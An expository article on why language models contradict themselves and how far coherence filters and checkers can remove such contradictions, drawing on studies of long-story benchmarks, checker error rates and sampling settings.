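# Contradictions in language model output and whether coherence filters can remove them completely

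## What a contradiction is and what a coherence filter does

People use large language models, which are computer programs that write text, to write stories, answer questions, play characters and run imaginary worlds. The text sometimes contradicts itself, so developers add checks that read a draft and then reject, replace or repair it. How much these checks can achieve depends on what counts as a contradiction and what it means to remove contradictions "completely".

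A short invented story shows the problem:

> The ferry to Orsa sails once a day, at noon. Ines missed it on Tuesday and slept at the harbour inn. On Wednesday she took the ferry and reached the island in time for breakfast with her brother. An only child, Ines had always hated to eat alone.

An only child has no brother, so the last two sentences cannot both be true. A contradiction is a pair of statements, made or implied by the same source, that cannot both be true under the same reading. The breakfast detail is harder to classify. A ferry that leaves at noon does not normally arrive by breakfast, but it could if the crossing took all night. Most readers would still call the detail a mistake.

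de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, set out a standard for each case. On the strict standard, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. Their working standard asks only that the two be extremely unlikely to be true together, because that is closer to what human readers object to. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" survive the strict test, since each could have sold the other a boat, but de Marneffe and colleagues label the pair contradictory. The two standards are easy to mix. The instructions to human annotators in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) state the strict rule and then offer as an example Mary on vacation in Florida and Mary working at the office, which a determined employee could manage on the same day. Any claim to have removed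 every contradiction presupposes a decision about cases like these.

Both sentences must also be about the same thing. "One of Pluto's moons is 25 miles across" does not contradict "Titan is 5,100 kilometres across", though a program that compares only the numbers may flag the pair as a contradiction.

Some contradictions need more than two statements. The statements that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cem, and Cem is taller than Ana are an example. Any two of them are compatible, but together those two imply that the third is false. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) gives a definition that covers such cases. If F is the set of all statements that hold in a story, a statement φ in F is a continuity error if the rest of F implies not-φ. The paper then adds the reader's background beliefs to the premises, because few stories state facts such as that an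 only child has no brothers.

Contradiction is a different fault from falsehood. If Ines reached the island for dinner with her cousin, the story would be consistent, but nothing in it would be true. A biography with a hundred correct facts and two different birth years is almost entirely true, yet it contradicts itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define both faults formally in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. A response contains a factual error if at least one of its statements lies outside the set of true statements about the world, and a logical inconsistency if two of its statements conflict with each other, whatever the facts. In their example, a model describes Joe Biden's record as president. It dates the start of his presidency to 2020, which is wrong by a few weeks, and then lists a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term under Biden's record, which conflicts with that heading.

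A contradiction guarantees that at least one statement is false but doesn't show which. Consistency is attractive to check because a checker can compare a text with itself, without a reference work. For the same reason, the check can't establish that a consistent text is true. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers ways to make a model's answers agree with one another, but reports finding no effective method for making them agree with reality at the same time.

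### Where contradictions occur

The Ines story contradicts itself within one text. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a model's writing, in which a hospital receptionist opens a file in the name of Michael Johnson, but the patient's identity card reads Robert Wilson.

A model's separate answers can also contradict each other. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing the personality that language models display, includes 73 pairs of opposed questionnaire items, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A consistent respondent should rate the two items on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. The models struggled with these pairs but did well on 38 others whose items meant nearly the same thing. A checker that sees one answer at a time cannot detect such contradictions, because each answer is faultless when read alone. Whether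 the answers should agree depends on the use. A novelist who asks for ten different endings wants them to conflict, but a patient who asks twice about a dose wants the same answer both times. This is probably one reason that Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of consistency in their survey of the research, *Consistency in Language Models*.

In a third setting, the text conflicts with a persona or world state supplied by the developer. A persona is a description of the person a model is told to act as, and a world state is a record of facts, such as who is in which room. Because the model speaks for that person or world, the description is treated as an earlier statement from the same source. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated patient whose persona says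 he or she avoids crowds but who becomes enthusiastic about large gatherings midway through a conversation. They compare each line with the persona and with every earlier line. They also ask diagnostic questions about the whole conversation, such as "is this person comfortable in company?", and compare the answers with those the persona implies, which can reveal drift that is not apparent in any single line.

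The number of comparisons grows quickly. Twenty lines make 190 pairs, and two hundred lines make 19,900.

### Contradictions that belong in the text

Under Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. Many apparent contradictions disappear once a reader supplies the missing time or respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives an example that dates back to Heraclitus, that sea water is healthy and not healthy, which is consistent once someone adds "for fish" and "for people". It also quotes a person who, when asked whether he was pleased, replies that he was and he wasn't, which listeners take to mean that he had mixed feelings. The same happens with vague words. In one experiment, most participants accepted that a man just under six feet was "tall and not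 tall".

A change of mind is not a contradiction either, because the two statements hold at different times. The same is true of news reports in which the death toll rises from one day to the next. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs from news, encyclopedia articles and similar sources, and concluded that such conflicts arise mainly because information gets updated or because different parties see an event differently. Neither is a fault in the writing, but it would be a fault for a single model-written report to give both death tolls without mentioning an update.

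Some conflicts in fiction are deliberate. The critic Wayne Booth called a narrator unreliable when he does not speak or act by the norms of the work. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) lists contradictory statements among the signs of such a narrator, as when a man calls himself a nobody and then points to a plane writing his name in the sky. Another sign is a second character who disputes the narrator's account, in which case the conflicting claims come from different sources. A filter that "corrected" either passage would damage the story. The models Brei and colleagues tested, from 2024 and early 2025, were poor at recognising unreliable narrators. Sclar and colleagues found that models from the same period made related mistakes, reporting a character's bluff or ordinary fairy-tale magic as a plot hole.

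An ingenious reader can excuse almost any contradiction, though, so a checker has to stop making allowances at some point. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another, and the usual explanation is that Arthur Conan Doyle forgot. Even published examples of errors are open to dispute. *Lost in Stories* counts it as an error when a shy pupil loudly praises herself in front of her class, although the story describes her classmates' surprise.

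### How a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after "On Wednesday she took the" the probabilities are 70% for "noon", 20% for "morning" and 10% for "next". The model will write "morning" about one time in five, contradicting the timetable.

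A setting called temperature changes these odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 "noon" rises to about 91% and "morning" falls to about 7%. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token. This removes chance, but it helps only if that token is consistent. Temperatures between zero and one are common. For part of their analysis of model-written stories, Li and colleagues used 0.7 and sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling many answers at a high temperature can make a model seem more inconsistent than it is, because it produces tokens the model would not normally choose.

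### Generator, checker and rule

A coherence filter works on the output of a generator, the language model that writes the text. The filter consists of a checker and a rule. The checker judges whether a text contains a contradiction, and may be a person, a small classifier, another language model or a logic program. The rule then determines whether to reject the draft, choose another one or repair the passage at fault. A checker without a rule only measures contradictions. For example, the checker in *Lost in Stories* extracts passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs and writes a report with quotations, but does not change the stories.

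Checkers err in two directions. The invented counts below describe one checker and 1,000 drafts.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory drafts | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Consistent drafts | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of contradictory texts that the checker accepts, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent texts that it rejects, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The share of accepted texts that are contradictory is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%, and it depends on how often the generator produces contradictions as well as on the checker. About 97.7% of the accepted texts are therefore consistent, even though the checker misses one in five contradictory texts.

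If a story has five contradictions and the checker finds only one, rejecting the whole story removes all five, but repairing only the one it found leaves four. For a filter that repairs text, the miss rate should therefore be the share of contradictions the checker misses, rather than the share of contradictory texts it misses.

Someone has to sort the drafts into rows before anyone can compute either rate, and most published figures are weakest at this step. Sclar and colleagues planted errors in short stories, had at least three people judge each one, and kept those that a majority accepted as real errors. They then paired the resulting 207 flawed stories with 207 unaltered originals. Their best checker reported errors in 14% of the originals, which is its false-alarm rate if the originals are free of errors. The rate is somewhat lower if a few of the human authors made mistakes, as Conan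 Doyle did. Human readers don't settle the matter either, because the students in the same study raised fewer mistaken objections than the best models but missed more of the planted errors.

### Three meanings of complete removal

A claim that a filter removes contradictions completely can mean that no contradictory text ever passes. This absolute removal requires a miss rate of exactly zero on everything the generator might write. The claim can also mean that contradictory texts pass no more often than a stated rate, such as one accepted text in a thousand. A third meaning is removal relative to a checker, where no text passes that this particular checker would flag.

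A rule that rejects every flagged draft achieves relative removal by construction, provided the checker always gives the same verdict on the same text. (A language model used as a checker may not, since it too can sample its words.) All 875 accepted drafts in the table meet this standard, but 20 of them are contradictory. Sclar and colleagues included in their comparison a dummy checker that answers "no error" to every story. Used as a filter, it would pass all 414 stories. Relative removal would be perfect because the checker flags nothing, but all 207 planted errors would remain. On their stricter score, which also requires a checker to locate the error, the dummy got 0.50 and the language model Llama-3.3-70B got 0.38.

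Abdulhai and colleagues make the same distinction in their notation. They write J* for an ideal judge that always recognises a contradiction and J_LLM for the language model that does the judging in practice. The claim that a filter removes all contradictions is about J*, but a filter can only act on the verdicts of the judge it has.

A developer can test a stated contradiction rate with a judge more reliable than the filter's own checker. If the judge reads 3,000 randomly chosen accepted texts and finds no contradictions, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. The result applies only to that generator and that kind of request, so a new model or a longer story needs a new test.

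A filter can remove every contradiction by rejecting all text, which gives a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Less obviously, a filter can reduce contradictions just by shortening the text, because a shorter text has fewer places where they can occur. For this reason, error figures are interpreted together with story length in the evaluation of *ConWriter* (2026), a story-writing system with built-in consistency control. A claim of complete removal therefore means little without an account of what the filter discarded.

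### Simulation quality

Contradictions do more damage when generated text is used to simulate people or a working system. Researchers use language models to play survey respondents, patients and customers, and draw conclusions from the output. Simulation quality is how closely a simulation's results match those of the people or system it represents. Abdulhai and colleagues cite simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single exchange, which could lead a counselling program trained on them to treat one kind remark as a cure.

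Consistency does not guarantee a good simulation. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) tested simulated survey respondents on 342 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as kind and unkind, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 by how reliably the respondents who accepted one word rejected the other. Scores ran from 0.06 to 0.99, and 83% of the pairs reached at least 0.75. "Impressionable" and "unimpressionable" scored only 0.309, because the respondents found a flattering sense for both words. Accepting both might not be a logical contradiction if the words are read in different senses, but the answers are still useless to a survey researcher. Even high scores would not show that the simulation is accurate, since the scale compares the simulated respondents only with themselves. Real people waver and change their minds, so a simulated population that never did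 would be a poor match for them despite its perfect consistency.

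## Long stories: how often models contradict themselves and how much checking each scene helps

Each new scene in a long story has to agree with everything before it, so a model that writes thousands of words has many chances to contradict itself. Li and colleagues, who reported the case of the hospital receptionist and the wrong name, built a set of 2,000 prompts called ConStory-Bench to measure how often this happens. Each prompt asks for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took existing stories from seven public collections and had a language model, o4-mini, turn each one into a prompt. One prompt asks for a story about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late delivery. Some prompts give only a starting situation, while others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a fixed beginning and end.

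### How the benchmark counts errors

The checker, also o4-mini, looks for five kinds of error in each story: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. These divide into 19 subtypes, most of which are contradictions in the ordinary sense. In one flagged story, a man's eyes are blue, then emerald eleven paragraphs later. A few subtypes are broader and include flaws that may spoil a story without making any two statements incompatible, such as a mystery that the writer introduces and then forgets, or a joke during a funeral.

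Li and colleagues calculate each story's error density by dividing its number of errors by its length in units of 10,000 words, then average the densities over all stories. A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the benchmark's released code counts the error subtypes in a story rather than every error, so three characters whose eyes change colour count as one error. This makes little difference for a model that makes few errors, but in one of their own tests the density rose from 6.2 to 9.3 when they counted every contradiction.

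### Error rates, length and distance

Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Five of them show the spread.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.16 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 0.38 | 1,442 |

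The highest error density here is about 30 times the lowest, but part of the difference comes from story length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M1 made almost the same number of errors per story, but MiniMax-M1 did not follow the requested length, and 40% of its stories ran to fewer than 1,000 words. One error in an 800-word story counts as 12.5 errors per 10,000 words. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also made equally few errors per story, though GPT-5 wrote seven times as much. To give credit for length, Li and colleagues also rank the stories written for each prompt by word count divided by one plus the number of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

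The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors therefore grew more slowly than the number of possible conflicts, since doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the pairs of statements in it. Models may easily keep most pairs consistent. The checker may also overlook more in a longer text, and Wan and Chen found signs of this in stories well beyond the benchmark's range. When their judge read whole stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, it reported an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions, so the count rose only about two and a half times while the length rose fivefold.

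The distance between a fact and its contradiction depends on the kind of error. On average, conflicting statements about geography were 31% of the story's length apart, and conflicting dates were 30% apart, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Errors in narrative perspective, such as a shift from "she" to "I", were only 5% apart. A filter that compared each scene with the previous one would catch many of these shifts but few of the conflicting dates. GPT-5's conflicting dates were even further apart, at 48% of the story's length, although the checker flagged only about 180 errors of any kind in its 1,990 stories.

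### How much the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker flagged 622 errors, of which 550 were planted, giving a precision of 0.884. It missed the other 45% of the planted errors. It found 63% of the factual errors but only 35% of those in narrative style.

Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found far fewer errors: 171 of the 1,000 according to the paper's text, or an average of 138.5 according to its table. A careful editor would probably find more, since the novelists were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, which is less than five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day.

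The published densities can be roughly corrected for the checker's mistakes. Multiplying by its precision removes false alarms, and dividing by the share of errors it finds adds back those it missed. For GPT-5 this gives 0.113 × 0.884 / 0.55, or about 0.18 errors per 10,000 words, which is roughly one error in every six stories.

The correction assumes that the checker does as well on GPT-5's accidental errors as on errors planted by a different model, which is doubtful. The checker flagged 72 errors that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story, but in GPT-5's stories it flagged only 0.09 per story in total. Either it raises far fewer false alarms on GPT-5's writing, or many of the 72 were real mistakes that the other model made by accident. Either way, the precision for GPT-5 could be quite different from 0.884. One of the paper's sample detections also looks like a false alarm. A narrator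 living under the ruins of an opera house describes a night when the house was full of life, which reads like a memory from before it was ruined.

The checker may miss more than 45% of accidental errors, because they may be subtler than planted ones. The true miss rate could also be lower, because some of the planted errors may not have been errors. When Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov asked human readers to judge the errors planted in the test stories for *Finding Flawed Fictions*, about 30% failed to convince a majority. Li and colleagues describe no such review. If 30% of their 1,000 errors were also unconvincing, the checker may have found as many as 550 out of 700.

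The choice of judge matters even more. In Wan and Chen's test, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a density of 6.2 when writing without any added checks. The same model scored 0.66 at a similar length in the evaluation of *ConWriter*, where o4-mini was the judge. The judges' instructions also differed, which can have a large effect. Wan and Chen told their judge to report errors only after a marker in the text. With the marker placed to cover every chapter, the judge raised nearly three times as many alerts as with no marker, and about the same share were genuine. *MUSE* (2026), another story-writing system, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge on 38 of the prompts. Densities are therefore comparable only within one study, and a more thorough judge might well give GPT-5 a density far above 0.18.

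### Comparison with human originals

ConStory-Bench has no scores for human-written stories, so it can't show whether people would do better. Ahuja and colleagues made such a comparison with shorter texts and models from 2024 and early 2025. They asked the models to summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and to retell 207 classic short stories in a modern setting. They then ran their best checker on both the originals and the new versions.

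The checker flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries. The summaries often left out an event that later ones relied on. In one original, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. One summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince when he should still be asleep. In the test of retellings, the checker flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by the best model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 53% of those by the worst (GPT-4o-mini). In one typical error, a talking horse surprises nobody in a modern town.

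The 14% may consist mostly of false alarms. The checker judged 74% of its test stories correctly, which implies that it flagged about 62% of the flawed stories and 14% of the sound ones. If a share x of the retellings is flawed, the checker should flag 0.62x + 0.14(1 − x) of them. A flag rate of 27% therefore implies that about 27% of the retellings are flawed, and a rate of 53% implies about 81%.

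These estimates assume that the checker is as accurate on modern retellings as on fairy tales. The comparison also favours the human authors, who chose their own plots and settings. A person told to move a talking horse to a modern town would face the same difficulty as the models, but the study has no human retellings. It supports the narrower conclusion that models introduced inconsistencies when they condensed or adapted consistent stories.

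### Checking each scene before the next

*ConWriter* applies a coherence filter as it writes the story. It first plans the story as a series of scenes and sets up two memories. The fixed memory holds the premise, the rules of the world, the characters' attributes and the style. The changing memory holds past events, the current state of each character and object, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

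Suppose the next scene should bring Ines, from the earlier example, to the island. The system retrieves the relevant facts and derives three sets of conditions from them:

- what must already be true (Ines is at the harbour)
- what must be true afterwards (Ines is on Orsa)
- what must not happen (the ferry leaves before noon).

The language model writes a draft with these conditions as instructions. The system then counts the conditions the draft violates, plus any violations in five broader areas, including timeline and characterisation. It accepts the draft only if the total is zero. Otherwise the model rewrites the sentences at fault and the system checks the draft again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The system also checks more closely any passages where the model was uncertain of its next word, since this uncertainty is a sign of coming contradictions.

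Only an accepted scene enters the story and updates the changing memory. If the check catches an early ferry, no later scene will treat it as fact. If no version of a scene passes, the system leaves the scene out. The finished story therefore contains nothing that the system's own check still flags, so removal is complete by that check's standard.

An outside judge, o4-mini, evaluated the stories using the ConStory-Bench procedure. The evaluation covered three language models and three minimum story lengths, with 20 stories for each combination. The comparison included DOME, an earlier system that revises its outline as it writes and retrieves stored facts before each chapter, but does not check whether a new passage is a valid continuation of the story so far. The table gives the number of errors the judge flagged per 10,000 words.

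| Model and minimum length | Direct writing | DOME | *ConWriter* | Reduction from direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 3,000 | 0.166 | 0.855 | 0.035 | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 6,000 | 0.411 | 0.471 | 0.073 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, 12,000 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.163 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3,000 | 1.066 | 0.697 | 0.134 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6,000 | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.297 | 54% |
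| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12,000 | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.326 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 3,000 | 0 | 0.129 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 6,000 | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.055 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 12,000 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 59% |

In every setting where direct writing produced flagged errors, the filter reduced their density by 51% to 87%. But in eight of the nine settings, the outside judge still found errors in stories that had passed every internal check.

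### How far to trust the reductions

The percentages are based on very few errors. In a separate test at 3,000 words, GPT-5's error density fell by 78%, from 0.314 to 0.068. The densities and word counts imply two flagged errors in 20 stories without the filter and one with it. The density fell by more than half because the remaining error was in a story of about 7,300 words, where one error adds less to the density than it would in a story of 3,200 words.

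The same effect makes the result for Qwen3.5-Plus at 12,000 words look better than it is. The judge flagged eight errors in the 20 directly written stories and five or six in the filtered ones. Errors per story fell by about a third, but the error density halved because the filtered stories were also 36% longer on average. One of them ran to about 38,000 words with a single flagged error, and a judge that reads a text that long in one pass is likely to miss many errors. Filtering still helps readers who want a longer story, but for those who want 12,000 words the improvement is smaller than the density suggests.

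Not all of the filter's gains can be explained by shorter stories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, the filtered and unfiltered stories were almost equally long, and flagged errors fell from 16 to 8. At 3,000 and 6,000 words, that model's filtered stories were shorter than its unfiltered ones, so the number of flagged errors fell by a larger percentage than errors per word. The filtered stories also did better in all eight comparisons where the unfiltered stories had flagged errors. If the filter made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 256 times. The comparisons are not fully independent because they use the same 20 prompts, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

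A harder problem is that the filter and the judge look for errors in similar ways. The five broader areas that *ConWriter* checks match the five categories that the judge scores. If a set of stories contains 100 contradictions and both checkers can detect only the same 55, the filter will remove those 55 and the judge will report a 100% reduction, although 45 contradictions remain. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, because the judge did find errors in filtered stories. Still, the filter removes the errors that are easy for a checker to find, so the judge probably misses a larger share of errors in filtered text than the 45% it missed among planted errors. A fairer test would use careful human readers or a judge that works differently.

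An experiment that removed one part of the system at a time suggests that each contributes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words, the error density rose from 0.13 to 0.75 without the changing memory, to 0.68 without the validation, and to 0.55 without the uncertainty monitor. The full system had one flagged error in 20 stories, while the reduced versions each had roughly eight to eleven. The reduced versions also wrote about twice as much, which accounts for some of the difference in counts but not most of it.

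On a sample of five prompts, the filter used about three times as many tokens as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, eight times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thirteen times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. In longer runs, when the check reported many violations to GPT-5, the model sometimes left the errors in place, or repaired them but missed the required length, so the study gives no filtered results for GPT-5 at 6,000 or 12,000 words. Its claim of consistent improvement applies only to the models with which the repair loop worked.

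### Zero errors in twenty stories

The judge flagged no errors in GPT-5.4-nano's 3,000-word stories, with or without the filter, but 20 stories are too few to show that errors were removed completely. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only error rates above roughly 14% of stories. If 14% of such stories contained an error that the judge would flag, the chance of finding none in 20 independent stories would be (1 − 0.14)^20, or about 5%.

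That limit applies only to errors the judge can detect. If the judge catches 55% of contradictions and each flawed story contains exactly one, the limit rises to 14% / 0.55, or about a quarter of stories. The same model had about three flagged errors across 20 stories of at least 6,000 words that it wrote directly, so a clean result at one length is weak evidence for another. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 clean texts, 150 times as many as the study used.

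### Better memory and novel-length stories

Some systems rely more on giving the model facts before it writes than on rejecting text afterwards. DOME is one of them, and its results suggest that stored facts alone don't reliably reduce contradictions. In the *ConWriter* comparison, DOME lowered the error density in five settings and raised it in four. Wan and Chen found it worse than direct writing with both models they tried. The two studies may have run DOME differently, since one recorded 16 to 32 language model calls per story and the other about 3,500.

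The form of a model's memory affects how consistent its stories are. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara, who moves it into a hollow book while he is away. A memory that stores only the key's present location leads the model to send Leo straight to the book, although he can't know the key is there. The paper's system keeps a separate record of what each character believes. With GPT-5 as the writer and 200 ConStory-Bench prompts, it scored 0.185 errors per 10,000 words, while four other memory systems scored between 0.385 and 1.125.

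Wan and Chen's own system, NstAgent, records each character's current state, past events and plot points that still need to be resolved, such as a clue that needs an explanation. The model reads this record before each chapter and updates it afterwards. It can also reread and correct earlier chapters, but it averaged at most 2.3 corrections in a story of 100,000 words, so most of the benefit must have come from avoiding errors in the first place. In stories of about 10,000 words, the density of all contradictions fell from 9.3 with direct writing to 6.4 with NstAgent when the model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent OpenAI model than any in the original benchmark, it fell from 8.0 to 6.8.

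At that length, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with a plain summary, rewritten after every chapter, as with the structured record. The record helped more as the stories grew. At 100,000 words the density was 9.4 with the summary and 7.2 with the record. To keep the judge from losing track, Wan and Chen had it report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the whole preceding story as evidence. If that stretch is typical, a 100,000-word novel written with the record still contains about 70 errors of the kinds the judge flags, though that count includes lapses of style and some false alarms.

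## Why text generators contradict themselves

Losing track of earlier facts is only one reason a model contradicts itself in a long story, so better memory still leaves many contradictions. They may also come from the text the model learned from, the way a program picks each word, or the model working out each answer afresh. Some of these causes weaken as models improve or reason before answering, but others hardly change.

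### Training on human text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a perfect predictor of consistent text would also write consistent text. The common explanation that models contradict themselves because pretraining rewards likely words rather than a consistent whole is therefore only half right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that writing one word at a time is no more to blame in a model than in a human speaker.

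Real predictors are imperfect, and training only weakly penalizes rare contradictions. The training loss for each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a story has 12,000 tokens and an average loss of one bit per token. At one point only "noon" fits the timetable, but the model gives "noon" 95% and "morning" 5%. Raising "noon" to 100% would reduce the total loss by 0.07 bits out of 12,000, or about six parts in a million. Without that change, the model will contradict the timetable in one of every 20 stories it continues from that point.

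The training text also contains contradictions. Dr Watson's war wound, for example, is in his shoulder in one story and his leg in another, and a base model that imitates its sources faithfully will imitate such mistakes. If an early and a late report of the same disaster give different death tolls, a model trained on both may write either. Developers train the base model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Kalai and colleagues note that this reduces some errors copied from the training text, such as common misconceptions.

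### Sampling unlikely words

Besides temperature, developers often use a setting called nucleus sampling. Starting with the most likely token, the program keeps tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p, and discards the rest. In the earlier ferry example, the model gave "noon" 70%, "morning" 20% and "next" 10%, so the program keeps only "noon" at p = 0.40 and all three tokens at p = 0.96.

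Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, measured the effect of the sampling parameter p on passages by GPT-3, a model from 2020. They used a classifier to label each passage as contradicting its prompt, following from it, or neither. As p rose from 0.40 to 0.96, the share labelled contradictory rose from 3.44% to 12.41%, while the share that followed from the prompt fell from 12.93% to 1.37%. A low p also had a drawback, because passages that followed from the prompt were often redundant.

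The classifier's labels are a rough guide to actual contradictions. Human annotators had marked errors in the same passages. Of the text they considered correct, the classifier labelled 1.7% contradictory at the low setting and 7.9% at the high one, so part of the rise may be false alarms. The classifier also detected only 20% to 25% of the text that people had marked as self-contradictory. It compared each passage only with the prompt, so it could not detect a conflict between two sentences in the same passage.

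A small risk of contradiction at each step adds up over a long text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a model which gives every possible text some probability will sometimes write a false one, and the same is true of contradictory texts. If a story has 500 places where the model could contradict an earlier fact, and the risk at each is one in a thousand, about 39% of such stories will contain at least one contradiction. Discarding unlikely tokens removes the risk at some of these places, but not where the contradictory token is among the likely ones.

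Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, and it is zero when the model is certain. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate token i. If "noon" and "morning" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If "noon" has 90% and "morning" has 10%, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

Li and colleagues compared the average entropy of whole stories by two open Qwen models with that of the passages where their checker had found errors. For the smaller model, the average was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 in the passages with errors, a difference of 19%. For the larger model, it was 1.14 and 1.28, a difference of 12%. They conclude that a model's own uncertainty can signal an error, and suggest that a system should run a check whenever entropy is high.

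The comparison supports using high entropy as a warning sign, but entropy alone can't establish whether a word is a contradiction. A model choosing a new character's name from ten equally likely options has an entropy of 3.3 bits, even though none of the names would contradict the story. A model that assigns a probability of 95% to "morning", which is wrong, and 5% to "noon" has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Errors also tend to involve names, dates and numbers, which may be hard to predict even when they are right. A fairer comparison would compare wrong dates with correct dates in the same stories.

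### Using what the text already says

Early language models contradicted themselves because they used very little of the preceding text to predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", any such model gets at least half of them wrong.

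Current models can usually read the whole story as they write, but they may still make poor use of a fact in it. The timetable in the opening paragraph affects the probability of "noon", but so does what the model learned in training about ferries, many of which leave in the morning. If that general pattern outweighs the timetable, the model writes "morning". Information can also be hard to use because of its form. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. Models receive such a word in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters hard to count.

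It is less clear whether distance from a fact makes models more likely to contradict it. Conflicting dates or places are about 30% of a story's length apart, but two statements placed at random would be 33% apart on average, so the gap isn't evidence of such an effect.

Stories with errors in factual details also tended to have errors in characterisation (a correlation of 0.30) and in world-building (0.26), while errors of narrative style were almost unrelated to the rest. This may be because the first three kinds all come from losing track of people, places and objects. However, Li and colleagues pooled the stories from all their models when calculating the correlations, so some of the link may exist only because weak models make more errors of every kind.

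### Answers worked out separately

When a user asks two questions in separate conversations, the model computes the second answer without seeing the first. The answers share only what the model learned in training. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested how consistent this makes the answers by checking whether GPT-4o repeats its mistakes. It made the same mistakes when they reworded or translated a question. But when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, the answers often conflicted, so GPT-4o may not draw on a single picture of the world.

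People are inconsistent in a similar way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and models.

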